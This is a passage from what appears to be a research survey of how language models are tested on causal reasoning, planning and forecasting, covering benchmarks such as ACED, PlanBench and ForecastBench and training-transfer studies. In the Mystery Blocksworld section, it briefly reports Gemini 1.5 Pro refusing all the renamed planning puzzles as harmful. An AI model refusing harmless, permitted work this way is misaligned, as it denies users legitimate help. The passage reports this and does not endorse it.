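A variable's *parents* are the variables that its rule depends on, so changing one of them can change the result. *Parent F1* measures how many of these links a model found and how many it wrongly added. If a system has ten links and a model finds nine and adds one false link, its precision and recall are both 90% and its F1 is 0.9. The *exact parent map* requires every variable to have exactly the right parents, so the model in this example would fail it.

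GPT-5.4's scores for individual variables and for whole maps could come from the same rate of error. It found the exact parents of 74% of the variables. In a system with four computed variables, independent errors at that rate would leave 0.74⁴, or 30%, of the maps perfect, so its low score for whole maps is not evidence of a separate inability to see the system as a whole. An imperfect map can also give correct predictions, because different rules can produce the same results on the interventions tested. About a quarter of the submissions in which GPT-5.4 predicted every table correctly had at least one wrong parent.

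Both search programs beat all nine language models by a wide margin. The programs follow fixed procedures and would be useless at anything else, so a high score on ReplaySCM doesn't require a broad ability. A low score doesn't rule one out either, because Batzoglou didn't let the language models use tools. They had to search through possible rules in their own text, while most people who can program would write a program to do it.

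Another version of the task removes most of the search by giving the model a working set of rules. The model has to write a different set that also fits the tables, then propose an intervention that would show which set is right. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 95% of these problems, but when it started without any rules, it found a set that fit the tables on only 11% of them. GPT-5.4 scored 84% with the rules and 62% without them. The successful answers mostly changed small details of the given rules, which makes the task easier. Still, choosing an experiment that separates two causal explanations is central to causal reasoning, and Gemini's low score on the main task does not reflect its ability to do this.

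### Agents that choose their own experiments

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) is a test in which a model has to gather the evidence itself. In one part, ACED-Repair, the output of a system such as a greenhouse or a data centre has dropped. The model can run 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a fix. It can choose among about 25 controls, set them to any level and run code on the results. The names and units are realistic, but the researchers assigned the causal roles at random, so knowing about real greenhouses doesn't help much.

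The data are often misleading. In some systems, a control that seems harmful in the records is the one that helps. In others, a control improves the reported output but not the real one. A fix passes if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best fix the researchers' own search found. To be accepted, the model must also give a mostly correct account of the causes.

In a second part, ACED-Query, the model is given the causal question and has four turns to collect data and answer it. It might have to list everything that affects a variable, or choose a treatment that helps most patients without harming a vulnerable group. The table shows how five of the models did on both parts. The repair figures are percentages of 54 systems in each model's first run, and the last column gives the best result from three ways of organising the model's work.

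| Model | Tested a relevant control by itself | Tried a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the causes | ACED-Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 50 | 50 | 41 | 77 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 44 | 50 | 43 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 39 | 39 | 17 | 94 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67 | 33 | 33 | 11 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 90 |

The two parts rank the models very differently. Gemini is among the best at answering stated questions but almost never repairs anything. This could mean that using causal evidence and deciding what evidence to collect are separate abilities, but the test format also affects scores. Astra's score on ACED-Query ranged from 41% to 77% depending on how Chen and colleagues organised its work, so its low rank there may reflect difficulty working within four turns more than weak causal reasoning.

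The steps at which the models failed are more informative. Astra usually moved a relevant control in the helpful direction. Its failed answers mostly lacked the right dose or a second control, which looks like a search problem. Claude Opus 5.5 tested every relevant control in the helpful direction in only 44% of systems. If a model moves a control in the wrong direction because of a correlation in the records, that is much closer to a causal mistake, since the model is treating the correlation as the effect of an action.

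Memory also affected Astra's results. A model normally receives only its latest result and its own notes, although it can reload earlier data with code. When Chen and colleagues gave Astra the full history, its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%. Sol showed no clear change, but its score had ranged from 22% to 43% over three identical runs, so a small effect would be hard to detect.

A simple procedure that ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with output, then tests them in turn, fixed 51% of the systems. The best model, Astra, averaged 53% over three runs. Both did poorly on systems with two independent causes, and no model fixed more than 6% of these. Chen and colleagues say that further experiments would be needed to tell whether a failure comes from causal reasoning, statistics or search.

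### Open-ended and visual counterfactuals

Many questions about what would have happened have no single right answer. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents 220 of them in a benchmark called WhatIfBench, including what would have happened if smartphones had never become common. The benchmark scores the explanation instead of the conclusion. GPT-5.4 breaks each answer into causal steps and checks what share the answer states and supports. It then grades the answer against a list of criteria for that question, such as whether it keeps to the premise and covers the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two.

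OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models, with 65 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59. The most common fault in weak answers was a missing step between a cause and its supposed effect. Of GPT-5.5's weak answers, 49% had this fault and 15% drifted from the premise.

The scores agree fairly well with human judgments (a correlation of 0.83, against 0.94 between human judges). But the first mark depends on whether an answer states its causal links clearly, not on whether they are true. A model that understands a case and explains it briefly could score lower than one that gives a detailed but doubtful explanation. It is also hard to say whether 65 is a poor score without knowing what a well-informed person would get.

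CausalARC uses coloured grids like those in ARC-AGI, but its questions have known right answers because a known causal model produces each grid. Researchers can change part of a grid and calculate what the rest would have been. *Stress-Testing Reasoning with Causal World Models* (Maasch, Kalantari and Khezeli, January 2026) compared three tasks: predicting such a counterfactual grid, identifying the logical rule that connects parts of a grid, and writing a program that produces the right output.

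No model was best at every task. Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost perfect at identifying logical rules, and some models were much better at predicting grids than at writing programs, or the reverse. These different rankings are only weak evidence that counterfactual and logical reasoning are separate abilities, because the tasks also differ in what a model has to produce and each score comes from at most 60 prompts.

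### Separating causal from logical demands

Invented variables prevent a model from recalling the answer, but they usually make the problem harder in other ways. With six variables, Corr2Cause requires a model to keep track of 15 pairs and rule out many of nearly 6,000 possible causal diagrams. A model that can distinguish correlation from causation could still make mistakes in these steps. Realistic questions are easier to follow, but the model may be able to recall the answer.

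The extra demands affected scores in some of these experiments. Gemini did far better on ReplaySCM when it had a set of rules to start from, and Astra did better on ACED when it could see its earlier results. Neither change involved explaining anything about causes to the model. The low scores on these tests therefore understate the models' causal reasoning by an unknown amount, and two models with the same score may have failed for different reasons.

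None of these studies shows that causal reasoning diverges from general reasoning. CLadder comes closest to a fair comparison, because it asks about observation and intervention in the same format. Yu and Zhou report scores on both kinds of question for small models, but these models were at chance on the observation questions, so their scores can't show whether the two abilities diverge.

A better comparison would use the table of eight countries. A tester could give a model the table, with invented names in place of wealth, chocolate and prizes, and a description of which variable affects which. The tester would then ask how common prizes are among the countries that eat a lot of chocolate, and how common they would be if every country were given a lot of it. Both answers come from counting the same eight rows. A model that answers 1/2 both times can count but hasn't distinguished observing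 from intervening. If some models reliably made this mistake on thousands of such pairs of questions, while others with the same score on the first question did not, that would be good evidence of a separate causal ability.

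## Experiments on foresight: planning and forecasting

Planning usually requires causal reasoning, while forecasting often doesn't. Researchers have mostly tested these two forms of foresight separately, using puzzles for planning and questions about the news for forecasting.

### Stacking blocks under other names

*PlanBench* (2022) introduced the best-known planning test for language models. Its most widely used problems come from Blocksworld, in which the model has to rearrange blocks one at a time. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is to have A on B. The model has to move C before it can move A, even though the goal doesn't mention C. A valid plan is to unstack C from A, put C down, pick up A and stack it on B.

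Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same rules and gives the actions misleading names. "Unstack" becomes "feast", "put down" becomes "succumb", "pick up" becomes "attack" and "stack" becomes "overcome". Each problem states what every action requires and changes, so a solver doesn't need the usual names. Another version uses random strings. The table gives the percentage of 600 problems that early models solved without a worked example:

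| Model | Usual names | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55 | 0 | Not given |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63 | 0.8 | Not given |
| o1-preview | 98 | 53 | 37 |

The GPT-4 figures come from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) and the others from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024). GPT-4 still solved only about 10% of the problems when Valmeekam and colleagues put the translation into the prompt, so not knowing what "feast" stood for doesn't fully explain its failure.

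However, the misleading names led Gemini 1.5 Pro to refuse all the Mystery problems, which it classed as harmful.

*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) provides the clearest case of narrow skill. Researchers trained a language model on planning problems with the usual names, and it solved none of the Blocksworld problems that used new names. It mostly wrote ordinary Blocksworld actions instead of using the new vocabulary, even when the researchers supplied the first step of the plan.

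*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, on the same 40 problems with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the names replaced by meaningless ones. The model's success rates were 68%, 63%, 48%, 38% and 40%, respectively. Renaming didn't change the shortest plans, so the problems themselves didn't get harder. The extra failures were all malformed or impossible actions, and some of the malformed ones may be errors in copying unfamiliar words rather than in planning.

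### Current planning scores

Renaming now makes much less difference to the best models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks, and checked every plan with a program. The models had no tools. The table gives the number of problems solved, with Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won part of an international competition in 2023, for comparison:

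| System | Usual names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini may have recognised some problems despite the random names, because its written reasoning often identified Blocksworld, Sokoban (a game about pushing boxes) and two other domains from their structure alone. It never identified the remaining four. If recognition explained its success, the random names should have hurt it more in those four, but it solved seven fewer problems in each group. This is good evidence of a planning method that doesn't depend on familiar words.

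Other recent scores are harder to interpret. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of a sample of Mystery Blocksworld problems and GPT-5.4 solved 33%. On four sets of PlanBench problems, GPT-5.4 averaged 28%, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be that much worse at planning, so the amount of reasoning it did before answering may account for much of the gap.

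GPT-5.4 also reached 100% on Mystery Blocksworld when it only had to translate the problem into a formal language, with some automatic error checking, and a conventional planner then found the plan. It could therefore understand the renamed problems but had difficulty finding the plan itself.

As with ReplaySCM, success on these tests doesn't require a broad ability. Fast Downward, another conventional planner, solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each. A language model that matches this score has planned without a purpose-built search program, but the score doesn't show whether it could plan other kinds of tasks, such as a house move.

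A planner should also be able to tell when no plan exists. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals. It recognised 27 of them as impossible and wrote out a complete plan for 54. It had solved 98% of the solvable problems, so testing it only on those would not have revealed this weakness.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Longer plans leave more room for error, and *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), started a public argument about what such errors mean. It tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, so 31 for five disks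 and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and on large ones the accuracy of both fell to about zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning.

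*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), largely written by Anthropic's Claude Opus, attributes the models' failures to the test. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet the models got zero for not finding one. In the Tower of Hanoi, the list of moves can exceed a model's maximum output, and one model said it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the 32,767 moves for 15 disks, several models succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have recalled it.

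Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this. They dropped the unsolvable crossings and the largest towers, and pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. They also had a good answer on output limits. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, well before the models would have run out of space. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens (small chunks of text) per move, the full list needs about 2,600 tokens, and the models could write 64,000.

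But a sudden collapse could also come from occasional slips, rather than from an ability that fails at a certain size. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve 73% of towers with five disks, 28% with seven and under 1% with nine, because the number of moves roughly doubles with every disk. Slips would also explain why the solution method didn't help, if the model already knew it. Shojaee and colleagues found that the collapse remained when they removed the randomness from one model's output, but a model without randomness can still make slips.

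Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, so that the length of the answer couldn't be an obstacle, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. In River Crossing, it reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that held four, but had trouble with four or five pairs when the boat held three.

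The solutions explain the second result. With four seats, one pair can row every other pair across, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs and no looking ahead. With three seats and five pairs, very few sequences work, and a crossing that looks harmless can make the puzzle impossible to finish. A simple rule also gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi. Long solutions to such puzzles are evidence of careful execution more than foresight. Similarly, in the theorem on short-sighted agents, perfect play on one-step goals gives no information about an agent's world model. Later models are also better at execution. Corrêa and colleagues report a valid 1,729-step plan from GPT-5.

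### Agents with a simulator

A model could plan badly because it can't predict what its actions will do. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, removed this obstacle by letting models try out actions in an exact copy of their environment. Nine models that accept images had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, find their way to a target, move objects with a robot arm and push boxes in Sokoban. Results for five of them, in percent:

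| Model | Cases in which it used the simulator | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21 | 47 | 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61 | 41 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 40 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22 | 37 | 33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6 | 35 | 27 |

Most models did slightly worse with the simulator available, and worse still when the researchers made them use it before every action. Some kept revising their plans without making progress. Others simulated only the action they already favoured, when comparing several would have been more informative. Models that consulted the simulator more often also failed more often, but this doesn't show that consulting it caused the failures, since models may consult it more on hard problems.

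The design may have put the simulator at a disadvantage. Qian and colleagues count simulated and real actions towards the same limit, so a model that uses the simulator has fewer moves left for the task. GPT-5 still did better with the simulator on some tasks, going from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban.

The models also answered questions about pictures, with a video generator available as the simulator. GPT-5 never used it, and scores hardly changed for any model. The generator sometimes produced faulty images, so ignoring it may have been sensible.

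The study shows that a model can have accurate predictions and still fail to use them well. However, the models it tested are old by late 2026, and it left out Claude and Gemini because of cost. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did check its own predictions in ARC-AGI-3.

### Predicting consequences without choosing an action

Qian and colleagues define foresight as anticipating how an environment will change, as distinct from making plans. In their example, a household robot opens a window to let out smoke, and the wind blows loose papers into a spill. The plan works, but the robot fails to foresee a side effect.

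*Thinking Ahead* (Gong, Fan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction using the term "foresight intelligence". According to the paper, planning tests for self-driving cars cover what the car should do next, while its own dataset, FSU-QA, covers what would follow from a given action. A model gets three seconds or more of video from a moving car and answers questions about the seconds that follow, such as what would most likely happen if the car turned left.

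The distinction is useful, but the two abilities overlap. A planner has to predict the consequences of each option before choosing one, and Gong and colleagues include choosing the best action in their full definition of foresight intelligence. They call the question about turning left counterfactual, but in Pearl's terms it concerns an intervention.

Llama 4 Maverick did best of 13 models on these what-if questions, with 24%, and GPT-5 got 21%. The small model Qwen3-VL-8B got 5%, but after training on about 18,000 FSU-QA questions it reached 50%. The test used new videos with the same question templates, so the model improved on new questions of a known type. Gong and colleagues didn't test the trained model on driving data from another source.

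Some of the other scores are poor measures of foresight. Five models got exactly 14.43% on questions about the relative positions of vehicles, which suggests that they gave the same answer nearly every time. Most models got over 90% on lane changes, probably because cars rarely change lanes.

The what-if answers also don't account for how other drivers would react. A program works them out by checking whether the car's imagined path would cross the recorded paths of other road users, but another driver might have seen the car turning and braked.

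### Forecasting real events

Questions about future events are the cleanest held-out questions, because nobody knows the answers yet, so they can't be in the training data. The tester records the forecast and waits for the outcome. Practice can still help, because a model can be trained on thousands of old forecasting questions with known outcomes, and new questions are often similar to old ones.

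Forecasters usually give probabilities, so a single outcome rarely proves them right or wrong. The *Brier score* measures their accuracy across a set of questions. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

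Suppose Ana and Ben forecast four events, of which the first two happen. Ana says 80%, 70%, 30% and 20%, and her score is (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.065. Ben says 100%, 90%, 0% and 90%, and his is (0 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.81) / 4 = 0.205. Ben did better than Ana on three of the four questions, but his one confident mistake added more to his score than all of her errors added to hers.

A good score can come from several sources. Take a railway where strikes happen in 5 months out of 100. The union holds a ballot before each strike, and also in 5 other months that end in a deal. Here are four ways to forecast the strikes:

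| Forecaster | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rate | 5% every month | 0.048 |
| Also follows the news | 50% after a ballot, otherwise 0% | 0.025 |
| Follows the news but is overconfident | 100% after a ballot, otherwise 0% | 0.050 |
| Follows the news and reads the negotiations well | 80% before strikes, 20% before deals, otherwise 0% | 0.004 |

The *base rate* is how often something happens in general. A forecaster who uses only the base rate gets a score that looks excellent because strikes are rare, even though the forecast is the same every month. Using news as well cuts the score by almost half, and lower is better. *Calibration* means that events given a probability of 50% happen about half the time, and the forecaster who lacks it does worse than the one who uses only the base rate. The last forecaster adds judgment about the particular case, which comes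 closest to what people mean by foresight. You can't tell from a Brier score of 0.05 alone which of these a system has.

The harness also affects results. After a tournament in autumn 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus surveyed 39 developers of forecasting programs, or bots. Its *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* concluded that differences between harnesses matter much more once everybody uses a leading model. A tournament result therefore reflects the whole system, including its news searches and any rules for combining several forecasts.

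### Past events and leakage through time

To separate these contributions, researchers have to run the same questions several times, for instance with and without news. Waiting for outcomes is slow, so they often ask the model to forecast past events from an earlier date. Paleka and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that information from after that date can leak into such tests in many ways, which makes the results hard to trust.

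The simplest way for a forecasting test to leak the answer is through training data from after the event. A search limited to old articles can also leak it if a website has updated a page but kept the original date. Even the choice of question can hint at the answer. If a tester in 2026 asks whether an obscure minister resigned in March 2025, the question was probably chosen because the minister resigned.

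In *ForeSci*, Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to close these gaps with a test of 500 tasks about the future of AI research. A system might have to predict which line of research will gain momentum, or name the obstacle that holds a field back. For most tasks the cutoff is the end of September or December 2025. Systems can't search the web, only a fixed library of papers from before the cutoff. The researchers chose model versions whose developers gave a knowledge cutoff before 30 September 2025. They also searched 5,000 answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 for names that appeared only after the cutoff. They found 117 suspicious mentions, read them, and judged that none was a leak.

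These are strong precautions, but the last one detects only explicit mentions of later papers. A model that had learned which topics became popular could give the right answer without naming any of those papers. Outsiders also can't check the developers' stated cutoffs.

ForeSci includes an experiment on access to information. The same models answered from memory, with a search tool for the library, or as part of one of three research agents that work in several steps. The table shows how well their answers matched later developments, on a scale from 0 to 1:

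| Model | From memory | With search | Best of three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.634 | 0.625 | 0.655 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.619 | 0.624 | 0.648 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.586 | 0.617 | 0.657 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.627 | 0.623 | 0.637 |

Search raised the score by more than a hundredth only for GLM-4.6. The agents did a little better, though picking the best of three inflates their results. The models' training may already have covered the field well enough to make search unnecessary, or the models may have had trouble turning evidence into a decision. Undetected leakage would also produce good answers from memory.

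Tian and colleagues found direct evidence that the agent had trouble making decisions. One answer scored 0.89 for how well its sources supported it but only 0.20 for matching what happened. It ranked a research topic last because the tools for it were immature, while the reference answer ranked the topic first for the same reason. The researchers then added a check between gathering evidence and deciding, which made the agent, for example, separate causes from symptoms before naming an obstacle. This raised the match with later developments by 0.028 on average. The gain is small, but it suggests that judgment was part of the problem. The answers aren't probabilities, so the experiment can't measure calibration.

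### AI forecasters against people

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have an exceptional record of predicting events. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 in October 2025, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). In 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems had probably caught up.

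The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard each set of questions was. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline has not been updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection is sound. The institute also says that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

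Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters see the market's current estimate. *The Copier Line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than this estimate, and that none demonstrably beat it. Most forecasters would have scored better by copying the estimate, so a very good score on these questions doesn't require any judgment about the event.

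Metaculus has people and bots forecast the same questions at the same time, so the human baseline is not out of date. In spring 2026, it scored 173 bots on 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of these questions, and Metaculus compared them as a team with the ten best bots.

In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led the bots by 20 points per question, and Metaculus saw no clear trend over the four quarters up to then. The points are logarithmic, so a lead of 20 means roughly that the professionals gave 61% to the actual outcome when the bots gave 50%. By spring 2026 the gap had almost disappeared. Ben Wilson (December 2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026.

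AI systems have also placed higher over time in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines. One of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551 in summer 2025. In a later Cup, people took the first two places and an AI system from Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AI systems then took the top two places in September 2026. A Cup has only about 50 questions, so luck strongly affects who wins. The tie with the professionals is better evidence that the best bots now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters.

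This is a real achievement on questions that could not have leaked. But the questions were short-term, had clear answers and were mostly about events with close news coverage. The result also doesn't show how much of the bots' accuracy comes from reading more news than a person can, and how much from judging it well.

### Whether foresight is one ability

Planning and forecasting scores both rose sharply between 2025 and 2026, but this is weak evidence of a shared ability because newer models are better at nearly everything. These studies don't show that foresight is a single ability, because none of them tested a range of models on both planning problems and questions about future events to see whether the models that did better on one also did better on the other.

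There are reasons to expect that a system's skill at planning won't always match its skill at forecasting. Scorpion Maidu plans about as well as the best language models in the comparison above but can't forecast an election at all. Blocksworld with random names requires none of the considerable knowledge of the world needed to forecast a strike. The result of every action in Blocksworld is also certain, so a planner never has to decide whether something is 60% or 80% likely.

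A better experiment would compare many models released at about the same time. Each would solve planning problems with random names and forecast events from the same set of news articles, without seeing a market price. Each would also take tests of general knowledge and of logic that involves no future states. If planning and forecasting scores correlated more strongly with each other than with the knowledge and logic scores, that would be some evidence of a common ability to look ahead. If forecasting instead correlated mainly with knowledge, and planning with logic, that would suggest "foresight" covers two different abilities.

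## Evidence from training and from inside the model

Correlations across models can't show whether most benchmark scores depend on one "deep" ability or on many separate ones that developers improve together. A training experiment, which is an intervention in Pearl's terms, gives better evidence than these observations because the researcher chooses which skill to improve and then checks which others change.

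Suppose a researcher makes three copies of a model. The first is trained on puzzles about which lever moves which wheel. The second gets the same amount of training, in the same format, on puzzles that involve no causes, such as sorting words. The third gets no extra training. All three then take tests that are less and less like the lever puzzles used in training: new lever puzzles, lever puzzles with unfamiliar names, stories about faulty boilers, planning problems and a vocabulary test.

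The second copy is the control group. It is needed because almost any training can raise scores for reasons unrelated to causal reasoning, such as teaching the model to put its answer where the scoring program reads it. If the first copy gains 12 points on the boiler stories and the second gains 10, practice with causes accounts for only 2 of the 12. Real studies usually include only parts of this design.

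### Practice in mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems alone. One copy learned by *supervised fine-tuning*, which here meant imitating a larger model's worked solutions. Another learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes its own solutions and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The table gives average scores in percent:

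| Tests | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 28 | 50 | 54 |
| Other reasoning | 30 | 45 | 51 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 46 | 21 | 53 |

The table has 51 where the paper prints 60, because the four scores behind that figure average 51. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing models and found the same pattern. Reinforcement learning in mathematics tended to improve models in other areas, while fine-tuning often made them worse at tasks such as following instructions.

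The "other reasoning" tests include ACPBench, a planning test on which reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 11% to 65%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gain for the same starting model, which scored 54% before any extra training and 66% after reinforcement learning on the same kind of mathematics data. In the first study, the untrained model probably gave many right answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. If so, mathematics practice improved planning by about 12 points, and the evidence that it improves foresight is weaker than the first study's scores suggest.

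ACPBench also accounts for most of the transfer to other reasoning tests that Huan and colleagues report after reinforcement learning. Their proposed measure of transfer divides the average percentage gain in other subjects by the average percentage gain in mathematics. They report 80% for these tests, but the figure would be about 15% without ACPBench.

Cheng and colleagues gave the same mathematics problems to Google's Gemma-3-12B, with quite different effects:

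| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 76 | 87 | 81 | 83 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29 | 35 | 31 | 31 |
| GPQA (science) | 42 | 47 | 38 | 36 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54 | 66 | 69 | 65 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 31 | 23 | 43 | 53 |

Planning improved in Qwen and got slightly worse in Gemma, while tool use got worse in Qwen and improved in Gemma. Whether mathematics helps with planning therefore seems to depend on the model. Gemma's results are a weak test of transfer, though, because its mathematics barely improved, so there was little gain to transfer to other skills.

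The damage from fine-tuning may also be smaller than it looks. Both fine-tuned models in this study scored exactly 0% on two of the 18 tests. Guessing would normally earn a few points, so the models had probably stopped answering in the required format.

One way to avoid this problem is to use a test that the model already answers in the right format before training. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) does this with GSM8K, which consists of school arithmetic problems. Training a small Qwen model to find counterexamples to mathematical claims raised its GSM8K score from 83% to 88% when the training included reinforcement learning. With fine-tuning alone, the score was 82%. This is more convincing evidence of transfer, but only between similar tasks, since both are mathematical.

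The subject a model trains on may matter less than people assume. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a second model grading the replies, improved performance in mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Without this comparison, researchers would have attributed the whole gain from mathematics training to the mathematics problems.

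Mathematics is not an especially good source of transfer either. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on one of six subjects at a time. Practice with tables raised scores on simulation tasks by 14.6 points, while the same amount of mathematics raised them by 5.0. Some skills hardly transfer at all. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a small model became very good at trading in a simulated marketplace, but its average score across five other social settings stayed about the same.

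### New abilities or better choices

A model can show transfer without having learned anything new. Before reinforcement learning on mathematics, the Qwen model in Cheng and colleagues' study solved 16% of the problems from AIME 2024, an American school contest, on a single attempt. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem, it solved 90% at least once. After the training, it solved 33% on a single attempt and 83% in 1,024. Some of the successes in 1,024 attempts are surely luck, since every answer is a whole number below 1,000. Still, the model could already solve most of what it solved after training, and training made it more reliable.

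On BoxNet, a puzzle task that the untrained model almost never solved, the model's success rate rose from 4% to 10% with a single attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts.

Cheng and colleagues explain such results with a mathematical model in which answering a question has two steps, choosing a strategy and carrying it out. Under their assumptions, reinforcement learning eliminates the strategies with less support from the training problems and keeps the AI model's original relative preferences among the rest. Suppose that, on a planning problem, an AI model works backwards from the goal 30% of the time, lists all the options 20% of the time, and copies a similar-looking problem 50% of the time. If training on mathematics eliminates the copying, the model will work backwards 60% of the time, because 30 / (30 + 20) = 0.6.

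If working backwards is the only strategy that solves the problem, and the model makes no mistakes, its success rate rises from 30% to 60%. If only copying works, the rate falls from 50% to zero. The same practice can therefore help the model with one task and make it fail another, without giving it a new ability.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies in real answers. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7 after training. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the untrained model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

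### Practice in causal reasoning

Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026), in *CauSim*, trained a small Qwen model on invented causal systems. Each is a short program whose variables have nonsense names. In a simple case, *dorv* might be twice *blix*, and *quem* might be *dorv* plus 1. If *blix* is 3, *quem* is 7. If somebody sets *dorv* to 10, *quem* becomes 11 but *blix* stays at 3, because effects don't run backwards. The model saw the whole program, tried to work out the answers, and then trained on its own correct solutions. The researchers tested it on new nonsense systems and on systems about medicine, which it had not practised:

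| Model | Nonsense systems (%) | Medical systems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 15 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after training | 39 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 22 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 | 61 |

The gain on medical systems was about half as large as the gain on nonsense ones. The model also improved on medical systems described in ordinary language and on causal problems from other researchers. The training transferred much better than in the Corr2Cause experiment, where merely renaming the variables undid a good part of the gain.

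The ability that carried over may not be specifically causal, however. Someone who is good at following a program line by line will do better on all these tests, even without knowing what an intervention is. A control group that practised following ordinary programs would show how much of the gain comes from this skill.

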